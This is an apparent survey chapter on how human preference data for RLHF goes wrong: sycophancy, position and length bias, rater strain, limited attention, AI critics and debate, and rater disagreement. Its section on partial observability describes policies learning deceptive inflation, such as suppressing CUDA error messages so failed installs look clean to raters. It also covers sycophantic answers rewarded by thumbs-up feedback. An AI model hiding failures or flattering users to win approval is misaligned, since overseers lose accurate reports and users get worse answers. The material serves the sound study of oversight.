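The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. It said other changes, including the use of memory and fresher data, might also have contributed. This account supports the idea that user feedback played a part but doesn't show how large that part was.

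OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results. None of the tests it used to decide on the launch specifically measured sycophancy. Asking more users whether they liked the model would not have made up for this, since their approval was part of the problem.

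### The order in which outputs appear

A rater may also favor whichever output she reads first. Suppose being read first adds 1 to an output's score, and A is better than B by 1. She picks A 88% of the time if it comes first and 50% of the time if it comes second. If each order is equally common, A wins 69% of comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.80 instead of 1.

Randomizing the order therefore keeps the better output ahead, though it shrinks the gap much as random errors do. If a developer always puts a new policy's answers first, the new policy gets the full advantage of that position, so an answer that is worse by 0.5 would seem better by 0.5.

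Language models that choose from a list are known to favor certain positions. Fein and colleagues found a related bias in reward models. When they moved the correct answer among options A to D in a multiple-choice question, the reward models' performance varied by 2 to 28% across positions. But this experiment moved options within one text, and a reward model scores each output separately, so we can't infer from it how the order of two outputs affects a human rater.

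A fixed advantage for the first output doesn't depend on what either output contains, and a developer can remove most of its harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* similarly reports that, for graded ratings such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", shifting all ratings by the same amount did less harm than adding random noise. A uniform shift is a special case of systematic error, so this result doesn't contradict the general idea that systematic errors are worse than random ones.

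In the paper's proposed method, the reward model learns a score for each output and a set of thresholds that separate the grades. If all raters become one grade more generous, the thresholds can shift by one grade while the scores stay the same. Some information is lost at the top of the scale, where two grades merge. Random noise is harder to correct for because it moves some ratings up and others down, which no change to the thresholds can undo.

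An older method, which Meta used for Llama 2, has less protection because it sets the extra gap for each grade by hand, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If all the ratings were too generous, the learned gaps would be too large.

A preference for long answers shifts ratings toward the first output when the first is longer and toward the second when the second is longer, so no single set of thresholds fits both cases. The reward model can fit the ratings better by giving long outputs higher scores, which builds the bias into the reward. The harm from a shared error therefore depends on whether the error follows a feature that the policy can change.

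### Raters under strain

Researchers usually look for the source of a bias in the outputs or in lasting traits of the rater. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that working conditions can also cause bias. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse, self-harm or violence may begin to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice. Such a shift would make their errors systematic, unlike those of a tired rater who clicks at random.

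If a share s of the comparisons comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by d, the overall chance rises by s · d. For example, if s is 20% and d is 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47, which gives the comforting answer a reward advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12.

This gap is small, but it can have a large effect on a policy. For an ideally trained policy, it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. If τ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

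Raters who work for the same vendor may also share schedules and material, which makes their judgments less independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, who provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters if judgments in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, which would remain even if every rater worked alone, but a developer who treats the 1,000 opinions as independent will be far too confident in the result.

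Nobody has yet tested this proposal on raters, and the numbers above are illustrations. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who view disturbing material for a living, and much less is known about people who compare AI outputs.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort should grow with exposure to distressing content, but checking this requires records that AI companies keep private. They also plan to give 200 prompts to public models and measure whether the answers become especially comforting when the user is in distress. This could show a pattern but not its cause. Their pilot would use three versions of Tulu 3, an open model for which GPT-4o, not people, judged the new comparisons. A better test would randomly assign raters to neutral or stressful conditions and have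 them judge the same pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such experiments and note that they would need ethical review.

### When the liking is real

People may simply enjoy long, warm or neatly formatted answers. If so, a comparison that favors such answers isn't obviously a mistake, and removing the preference from the reward would make the policy worse at giving people what they want.

Whether a shared preference counts as an error depends on the reference standard. Fein and colleagues object to the influence of length only when it makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, which is a mistake however much people enjoy reading the wrong answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues take the majority of human judges as their standard, so a preference that most people share can't be an error in their study. By that standard, the reward models' strong preference for lists is mostly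 accurate.

Training a reward model against a preference that people really have can make it disagree with them more. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had more of an unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 17 to 23 percentage points for jargon and vagueness. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models already favored lists about as much as people did.

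Raters' explanations are some evidence that many of these preferences are deliberate. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment for which raters had written their reasons. According to an AI judge, 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one feature that the researchers' method had found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random. But people aren't always good at explaining their choices, and a rater swayed by a confident tone is unlikely to write that down.

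Raters may also not all share a real preference. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. The time at which users judge warmth matters too. Users liked the withdrawn version of GPT-4o when they tried it, and OpenAI later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A warm answer that encourages a bad decision could satisfy a user today but not match what she would want next month.

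A reward model can also generalize wrongly from a preference that is real and reasonable. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The raters had good reason to reject those answers, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

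## Errors from what raters cannot see or check

Raters approved of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object because the flat images they watched gave little sense of depth. Even careful, unbiased raters could have made this mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, reports that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth.

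A rater can also have all the evidence in front of her but lack the time or skill to check it.

### Judging from part of the evidence

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training does when raters see only part of what happened. Let s be everything that happens while the policy works, and o the part that the rater observes, such as a log file. She forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events that could lie behind o. She then judges the output by its expected reward under that belief:

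apparent reward of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) · G(s)

Here G(s) is the total true reward. The rater chooses between outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model, but with apparent rewards in place of true ones. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption because real raters also make other mistakes.

A standard reward model trained on enough of these choices learns the apparent reward. Raters overestimate some outputs and underestimate others, so for any policy

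apparent performance − true performance = average overestimation − average underestimation

Suppose the policy with the best apparent performance is not the one with the best true performance. Compared with the truly best policy, it looks better but does worse, so the left side of the equation is larger. Overestimation must then be higher, underestimation must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues define two outcomes:

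- In deceptive inflation, average overestimation and apparent performance both rise. The policy looks better than it is, whether or not anything in it resembles an intention to deceive.
- In overjustification, average underestimation falls but so does true performance. The policy gives the rater a more accurate picture at too high a cost.

The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

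They prove that if the policy with the highest apparent reward is not truly the best, at least one of these outcomes must occur, and vice versa. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In one of the paper's examples, a policy has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that runs on the card. The policy can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. The rater sees only the log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors are suppressed. If the installation fails, the log shows an error unless the policy suppressed it, in which case the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the policy had skipped CUDA.

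The paper's results imply that a hidden failure is worth 6 less than skipping CUDA. Suppose a visible failure is worth 5 less than skipping CUDA, and a rater who finds nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. She values that log at 0.5 × (−6) = −3, so a hidden failure seems 2 better than a visible one when it is actually 1 worse. If half of all installations fail, suppressing errors raises apparent performance by 1 and lowers true performance by 0.5. The rater then overestimates the policy by 1.5 on average, and training produces deceptive inflation.

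A more suspicious rater would stop this. With these numbers, the policy no longer gains from hiding errors once she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose she puts that chance at 90%, and only 10% of installations succeed, so skipping CUDA is the best choice. Skipping leaves the log empty, and she values an empty log at −5.4, which is worse than a visible error. The policy therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows up in the log.

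Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated rater with such beliefs, and in this example the policies switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the theory predicted. In a second example, a successful installation prints no message by default. If the rater is too suspicious when she sees no message, the policy learns to print long logs that she would rather not read.

A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could account for them when fitting the reward. In three of four test settings, this produced the best policy where standard training had not, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth setting, the policy still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the policy suppresses errors, so the rater's comparisons can't be used to measure how much they would mind the suppression. In practice,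 developers also don't know raters' beliefs, which differ between people, and nobody has a detailed belief about the entire state of a complex computer system.

Raters sometimes have to judge from a partial view. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long videos, an AI model picked out the key moments for raters, who then compared answers. They chose the intended answer 93% of the time, so the selection usually seems to have been good enough. But if the model misses a decisive moment, every rater who relies on it will miss that moment too.

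### Close pairs and hidden differences

When raters split almost evenly, the two outputs may be nearly equal in quality. One may also be much better in a way that few raters notice, for example because the other contains a subtle factual error. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases by giving each pair its own level of attention, β:

ln[P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A)] = η + β · (R(A) − R(B))

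R is the reward the rater would assign after considering everything relevant. η covers influences unrelated to that reward, such as the order of the outputs. In the model described earlier, the rationality constant β is the same for all pairs, but here it is small when a difference is hard to see.

Suppose A is better than B by 4, but raters notice the difference only one time in five and guess otherwise. A rater who notices it picks A 98% of the time, so overall

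P(A preferred to B) = 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.5 = about 60%

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a gap of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.4, which is a tenth of the true gap. Fully attentive raters would produce the same data for a pair with a true gap of 0.4.

Raters who miss the difference are equally likely to pick either output, so a majority vote can still find the better one, but it takes about 70 raters to be right 95% of the time. A single rater who always notices the difference would be right more often. Xing proves that, when the signal is weak, halving raters' attention roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The reward model would still learn a gap of 0.4 between the two outputs, however many people voted.

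Raters who miss a flaw may not guess evenly. If B is more fluent and 65% of these raters choose it for that reason, A wins only 48% of comparisons. A mild preference for fluent writing is then enough to outweigh a large difference in quality, because so few raters see that difference.

### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Hidden differences can also put the reward model's scores in the wrong order when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C but barely notice that A is better than either. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry fit for one version of the example:

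| Pair | True gap | Share choosing the better output | Gap implied by that pair alone | Gap in the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| A and C | 2 | 60% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B and C | 1 | 88% | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The fitted scores put B above A, although most raters prefer A to B. No set of scores can match the raters' preferences on all three pairs. Since B seems to beat C by a lot and A seems to beat C by only a little, the best compromise places B slightly above A. A policy trained on these scores would favor B, the second-best output.

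The reversal depends on raters noticing differences better in some pairs than in others. If they noticed every difference equally well, all the gaps would shrink by the same factor and the order would stay correct. The reversal also depends on how often the developer compares each pair, which Xing assumes is equal for all three. When choices are close to 50–50, the correct order returns if the developer compares A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Xing derives the reversal for these near-even choices, but it also holds for the larger gaps in the table.

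Neither more comparisons in the same proportions nor a larger reward model would help, because many combinations of reward, attention and outside influences fit the same choices equally well. The developer needs information from another source about how reliable each choice is. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper from 2024, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's choice is expected to match her true preference. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

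Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. After he removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 language models remained. No set of scores could match about 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The misfit was small but statistically significant, and it weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each side. Uneven attention could explain it, but so could pooling votes from people with different tastes or on different kinds of prompts.

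Response times may help to separate close pairs from hidden differences. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice showed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But these participants could see both bars. A rater who misses a false claim in an essay has no reason to slow down, so a quick answer doesn't prove that the difference was obvious.

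### Time and skill

Many raters have to choose before they have checked everything. The instructions in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of evaluations of legal work, tell raters to spend at most 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they feel a precise answer needs longer. When comparing two answers, they must choose one even if it "feels like a coin toss". If they haven't found the difference when time runs out, the dataset records their guess as a preference. The discussion of reward hacking below covers experiments that tested time-limited raters on reading and programming tasks before and after the policy's training.

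More practice seems to make raters more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid online raters whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The raters could research each claim online. The study scored their answers against labels from high-quality raters, so a mistake in those labels could make a correct answer count as wrong. Without AI help, raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one. Both rounds drew on the same pool of raters but not necessarily the same individuals, so practice may not explain the whole gain.

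*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that new raters typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to label videos with at least 90% accuracy. This training was the project's largest cost and the main reason the researchers limited their first release to about 4,000 videos.

These studies measured judgments of single outputs, so their error rates don't carry over directly to comparisons. A comparison may be easier if one output makes an error in the other stand out, or harder because the rater has two outputs to check.

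### Evidence, debate and critiques

A developer can also give raters tools that make checking easier. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for inspecting large numbers of AI-written explanations. In a controlled study, participants found more of the problematic explanations with this tool than with a simpler one, even in a short session. The study compared tools, so it doesn't show how many more problems people would have found with extra time.

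Jain and colleagues tested which kind of AI help works best for fact-checking. They built an assistant that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and a tenth had no help. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right on about 60% of them, less often than unaided raters.

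Raters who worked alone were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only the search results and quotations. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement. The quotations helped when the assistant's verdict was correct and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, possibly because a wrong verdict can still come with useful evidence.

Other researchers have tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both with non-experts on scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half started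 with a false belief about the subject.

After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who started with mainstream beliefs.

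These gains are real but modest. In the newer study, people still chose the wrong answer after more than 40% of debates. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Jain and colleagues tried a one-turn version of debate and found no benefit, perhaps because their raters could already look up the facts.

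Critiques help raters more directly, by pointing to specific flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticize code written by other models. The critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, and for naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the critics' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

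### When the helper is wrong

The main objection to AI help is that it may replace the rater's errors with the helper's. McAleese and colleagues' AI critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject correct code. Teams of contractors and critics reported fewer nonexistent bugs than critics working alone and caught about as many real ones, so human judgment filtered out some of the critics' mistakes.

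Newer systems still make such mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The best-rated human reviewer's comments were correct 92.3% of the time, and the AI reviewers' comments were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. The AI reviewers also raised more significant issues, so ignoring them would have meant missing useful criticism.

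The harm done by an assistant's mistakes depends on what it shows the rater. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, raters were right on 86% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 71% without help. On sentences that the assistant had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than raters working alone. The assistant was right on about 60% of all the sentences, so a loss of about 23 points where it was wrong would cancel the 15-point gain where it was right. With the same gain and loss, an assistant that was right 90% of the time would have raised raters' overall accuracy by about 11 points.

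Raters can be more accurate on average and still make more systematic errors if they all read the same wrong critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a possible example. Four people who rated a research paper from one AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only one paper, and the scores may have been closer by chance or because the critique was accurate.

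However, people don't always follow an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey on a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Only 13.8% of respondents said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and almost half said that it had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. But these are self-reports, and a reader may not realize how much a critique has influenced her.

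The risk is greater if the helper argues persuasively for a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a single model advised human and AI judges. Stronger advisers persuaded the judges more often, and since they argued for the wrong answer half the time, they made the judges less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in similar experiments with human advisers, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A helper built to be useful would not normally argue for a randomly chosen answer, so these experiments are closer to a worst case than to ordinary assistance.

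The value of help also depends on raters' own skill. In the later round of Jain and colleagues' study, when unaided raters had become more accurate, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the assistant's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. In an earlier round, dividing the work between raters and the assistant gave better results than either achieved alone. The researchers accepted the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of raters who had seen its evidence. This method was right on 91.3% of the full set of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

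It is uncertain whether this kind of help can keep up as policies improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that larger models write better critiques but also produce outputs that are harder to criticize. It also cites a 2025 study in which oversight succeeded less often as the system under review grew stronger relative to its overseer. That study used four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code.

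## Labels that differ without being mistakes

A rater can see everything relevant, judge it carefully, and still disagree with other raters or with the synthetic oracle. She may have different preferences, she may be answering a different question from the one the reward model assumes, or she may have had no preference until someone asked for one. None of these answers is simply an error, but a reward model can still learn something false from them.

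### When raters want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the rater's identity, the day of the week, or the criterion the developer told her to apply.

Their example is an AI assistant for college applicants. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find this information a small nuisance, with a value of −1, while the other 20% have low incomes and give it a value of 10. If all users choose what is better for them, the grant information wins 20% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. But the average value of the information is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10,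 or +1.2. The fitted gap would still be −1.39 if low-income students valued the information at 100, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares.

With three outputs, pooling can produce a ranking that no rater holds. Suppose that answer A covers admissions, B covers admissions and financial aid, and C covers only financial aid, and that 60% of the raters rank them A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. If the developer compares each pair equally often, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The best-fitting scores put B 0.3 above A and 1.5 above C, so the reward model learns the order B, A, C, even though most raters prefer A to B.

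Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. Here B averages 70%, A 60% and C 20%, so B comes first. The reward model shares the rule's known weaknesses. One is that the ranking of A and B depends on C, without which A would have come first. Another is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

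Pooling isn't always harmful. B may be the best single answer for this population, since nobody ranks it last. The fitted order also matches the order of average rewards if raters' differences from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because users differ far more about the grant than about most other content. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone.

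In HH-RLHF, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both halves has no information about which criterion applied. Researchers tested the effect of this hidden context by giving reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. The harmlessness model did no better than chance at predicting which answers raters found helpful. The combined data would contain this conflict between criteria even if every rater had followed her instructions perfectly.

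### Judging the decision or the reward

The usual formula assumes that raters comparing clips of behavior prefer the clip with more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. It describes two clips of a fast-moving car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has more reward, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the coming crash falls outside the first. The researchers suspect that most people would still prefer the second clip. That preference would count as an error if checked against a synthetic oracle that adds up the reward in each clip.

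They measure the quality of decisions by regret, which is how much a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. In a task where actions have predictable results,

regret = best return from the start − (reward in the clip + best return from the end)

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1, so the best return from the start is −5. If it takes two steps toward the goal, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. If it takes two steps away, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. The total reward in both clips is −2, so the usual formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If regret replaces reward, the formula predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

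In tasks involving luck, Knox and colleagues judge an action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. They think people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and the interface.

To find out which people do, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step cost a small amount that depended on the road. Participants first learned these values as dollar amounts and practiced driving the van, so ignorance of the reward is unlikely to explain their choices. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

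Regret predicted these comparisons better than collected reward did. Its cross-entropy loss on held-out data was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for collected reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving the participants' actual choices probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. Neither model predicts individual choices well, so some choices may still be random slips. But policies learned under the regret model also tended to perform better, even though the researchers had gathered a second batch of comparisons solely to help the collected-reward model. Without that batch, the collected-reward model produced a policy worse than moving at random.

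The distinction disappears for two complete answers to the same prompt if nothing follows them, because neither the starting point nor later events can then differ. It could matter more for one turn in a long conversation, or for the first steps of an agent's work, where the rater may be judging what comes next.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when judgments about decisions are treated as judgments about reward. The confusion does no harm in the ideal case, where the reward model gives 0 to each best move and a negative score to every other move, because a policy then gets the highest total by always making the best move. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't establish where zero lies. Knox and colleagues note that if raters are assumed to add up reward, rewards of −1 and +1 per step predict exactly the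 same choices. But a policy that loses 1 per step will hurry to the goal, while one that gains 1 per step will avoid it.

### Beliefs about the agent

Regret compares a clip with what a perfect agent could do, but the rater may not expect the agent to be perfect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who expects the car to drive well prefers the cliff road. If the trained policy can't drive that well, her comparison teaches it to take a road where it may fall off. A rater who expects the car to drive badly prefers the inland road, which wastes time if the car can drive well.

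Their model replaces the best possible return with the return that the rater expects from the agent she imagines. In a simplified setting, they prove that if her estimate for one action differs by δ from the most useful belief, the policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.9, a difference of 1 can lower the expected return by up to 10.

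They then simulated an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated rater had her own belief about how often it did so.

| Rater's belief about random moves | Agent never moves at random | 10% random moves | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
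| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The numbers are the trained policy's average returns. Raters with accurate beliefs about the agent produced the best result in three of the four columns. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, a rater who assumed it never did so was more useful than one who knew the truth. Raters who overestimated a clumsy agent taught it to walk near the cliffs.

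To test whether real people's beliefs have this effect, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated self-driving car that drove well and others a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

Participants who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to have the more cautious average than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and used only answers given with extreme confidence. A crash video might also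 make people more cautious about driving in general, and this design can't separate that effect from a belief about the particular car.

A rater with a false belief about the car is mistaken, but her comparison may follow sensibly from that belief. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's known limitations or showing them its current behavior as training proceeds. Neither step would necessarily make the usual formula apply, since some raters may also choose whatever they think will guide the agent's learning.

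### Preferences made up on the spot

In the cases so far, raters had preferences, even if the reward model learned them incorrectly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri et al., 2026) questions whether raters always have them. The paper uses "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no real opinion but gives one to complete the task. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, based on whatever considerations come to mind. She may sincerely hold it then, but choose differently when another consideration seems more important.

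They looked for signs of both in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model's numerical representations of the text to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, which they say is more than roughly one standard deviation of a rater's usual shifts. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

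These rates are less alarming because similar prompts often deserve different scores. PRISM raters were scoring responses, and the same prompt can receive a good response once and a bad one another time. In a smaller set of 135 PRISM pairs with identical prompts and scores at least 15 points apart, only 65 had nearly identical responses. From the totals in the larger analysis, we calculate that scores differed by 15 points or more in about 52% of loosely similar pairs and 55% of pairs with identical prompts. If the measure mainly detected raters contradicting themselves on the same material, we would expect the rate to depend on how similar that material was. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the stability of the rate as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect it if most of the score differences came from differences between the responses.

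A stricter test left 44 cases in which a rater scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and attributed most of the rest to confusion about the task. These cases show that raters contradict themselves, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency.

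The PluriHarms result comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers say that in four of those pairs the two prompts differ in substance. In one pair, the first prompt is about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the second is about gaining the trust of teenagers. A rater who scores these two prompts differently may be paying close attention. Roughly two-thirds of the large differences in scores came from the four pairs that differ in substance.

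The other three pairs are better evidence. In one, both prompts are about how to find weaknesses in an app by taking its code apart, and their average scores were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3). Yet 22.2% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. These raters had passed attention checks, so carelessness is a less likely explanation. But one prompt excludes exploiting the weaknesses and the other includes a request for detailed steps, so some raters may have noticed a difference that mattered to them.

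### What filtering does

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what would happen if a developer dropped inconsistent raters. For this test they used a different measure of inconsistency, which compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of her scores. They then drew groups of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Filtering out the more inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

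The raters kept after filtering gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so filtering changed whose standards counted as well as how stable the answers were. In an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did, so some verdicts change whichever half the developer keeps. The consistency measure may also penalize careful raters, because someone who distinguishes mild from severe prompts within a theme will give more varied scores than someone who rates them all alike. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

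### Three views of disagreement

Some developers treat disagreement as noise and pool all raters' labels. Pooling gives a widely used system the default behavior it needs without collecting personal information about raters, and it averages out random errors. It also gives little extra weight to people with extreme preferences. This would be unfair to a low-income student who needs the Pell Grant, but it may help protect against a small group with dangerous demands. Defenders can add that systems trained this way work well in practice, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the tests used to show this may have the same flaws as the training data.

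Others think that disagreement often reflects real differences, which a reward model should represent. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each output a range of possible rewards, for example a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 1 between the means, A wins 76% of the time if both standard deviations are 1, but only 56% if both are 5. Close votes can therefore reveal a contested output instead of making it look average.

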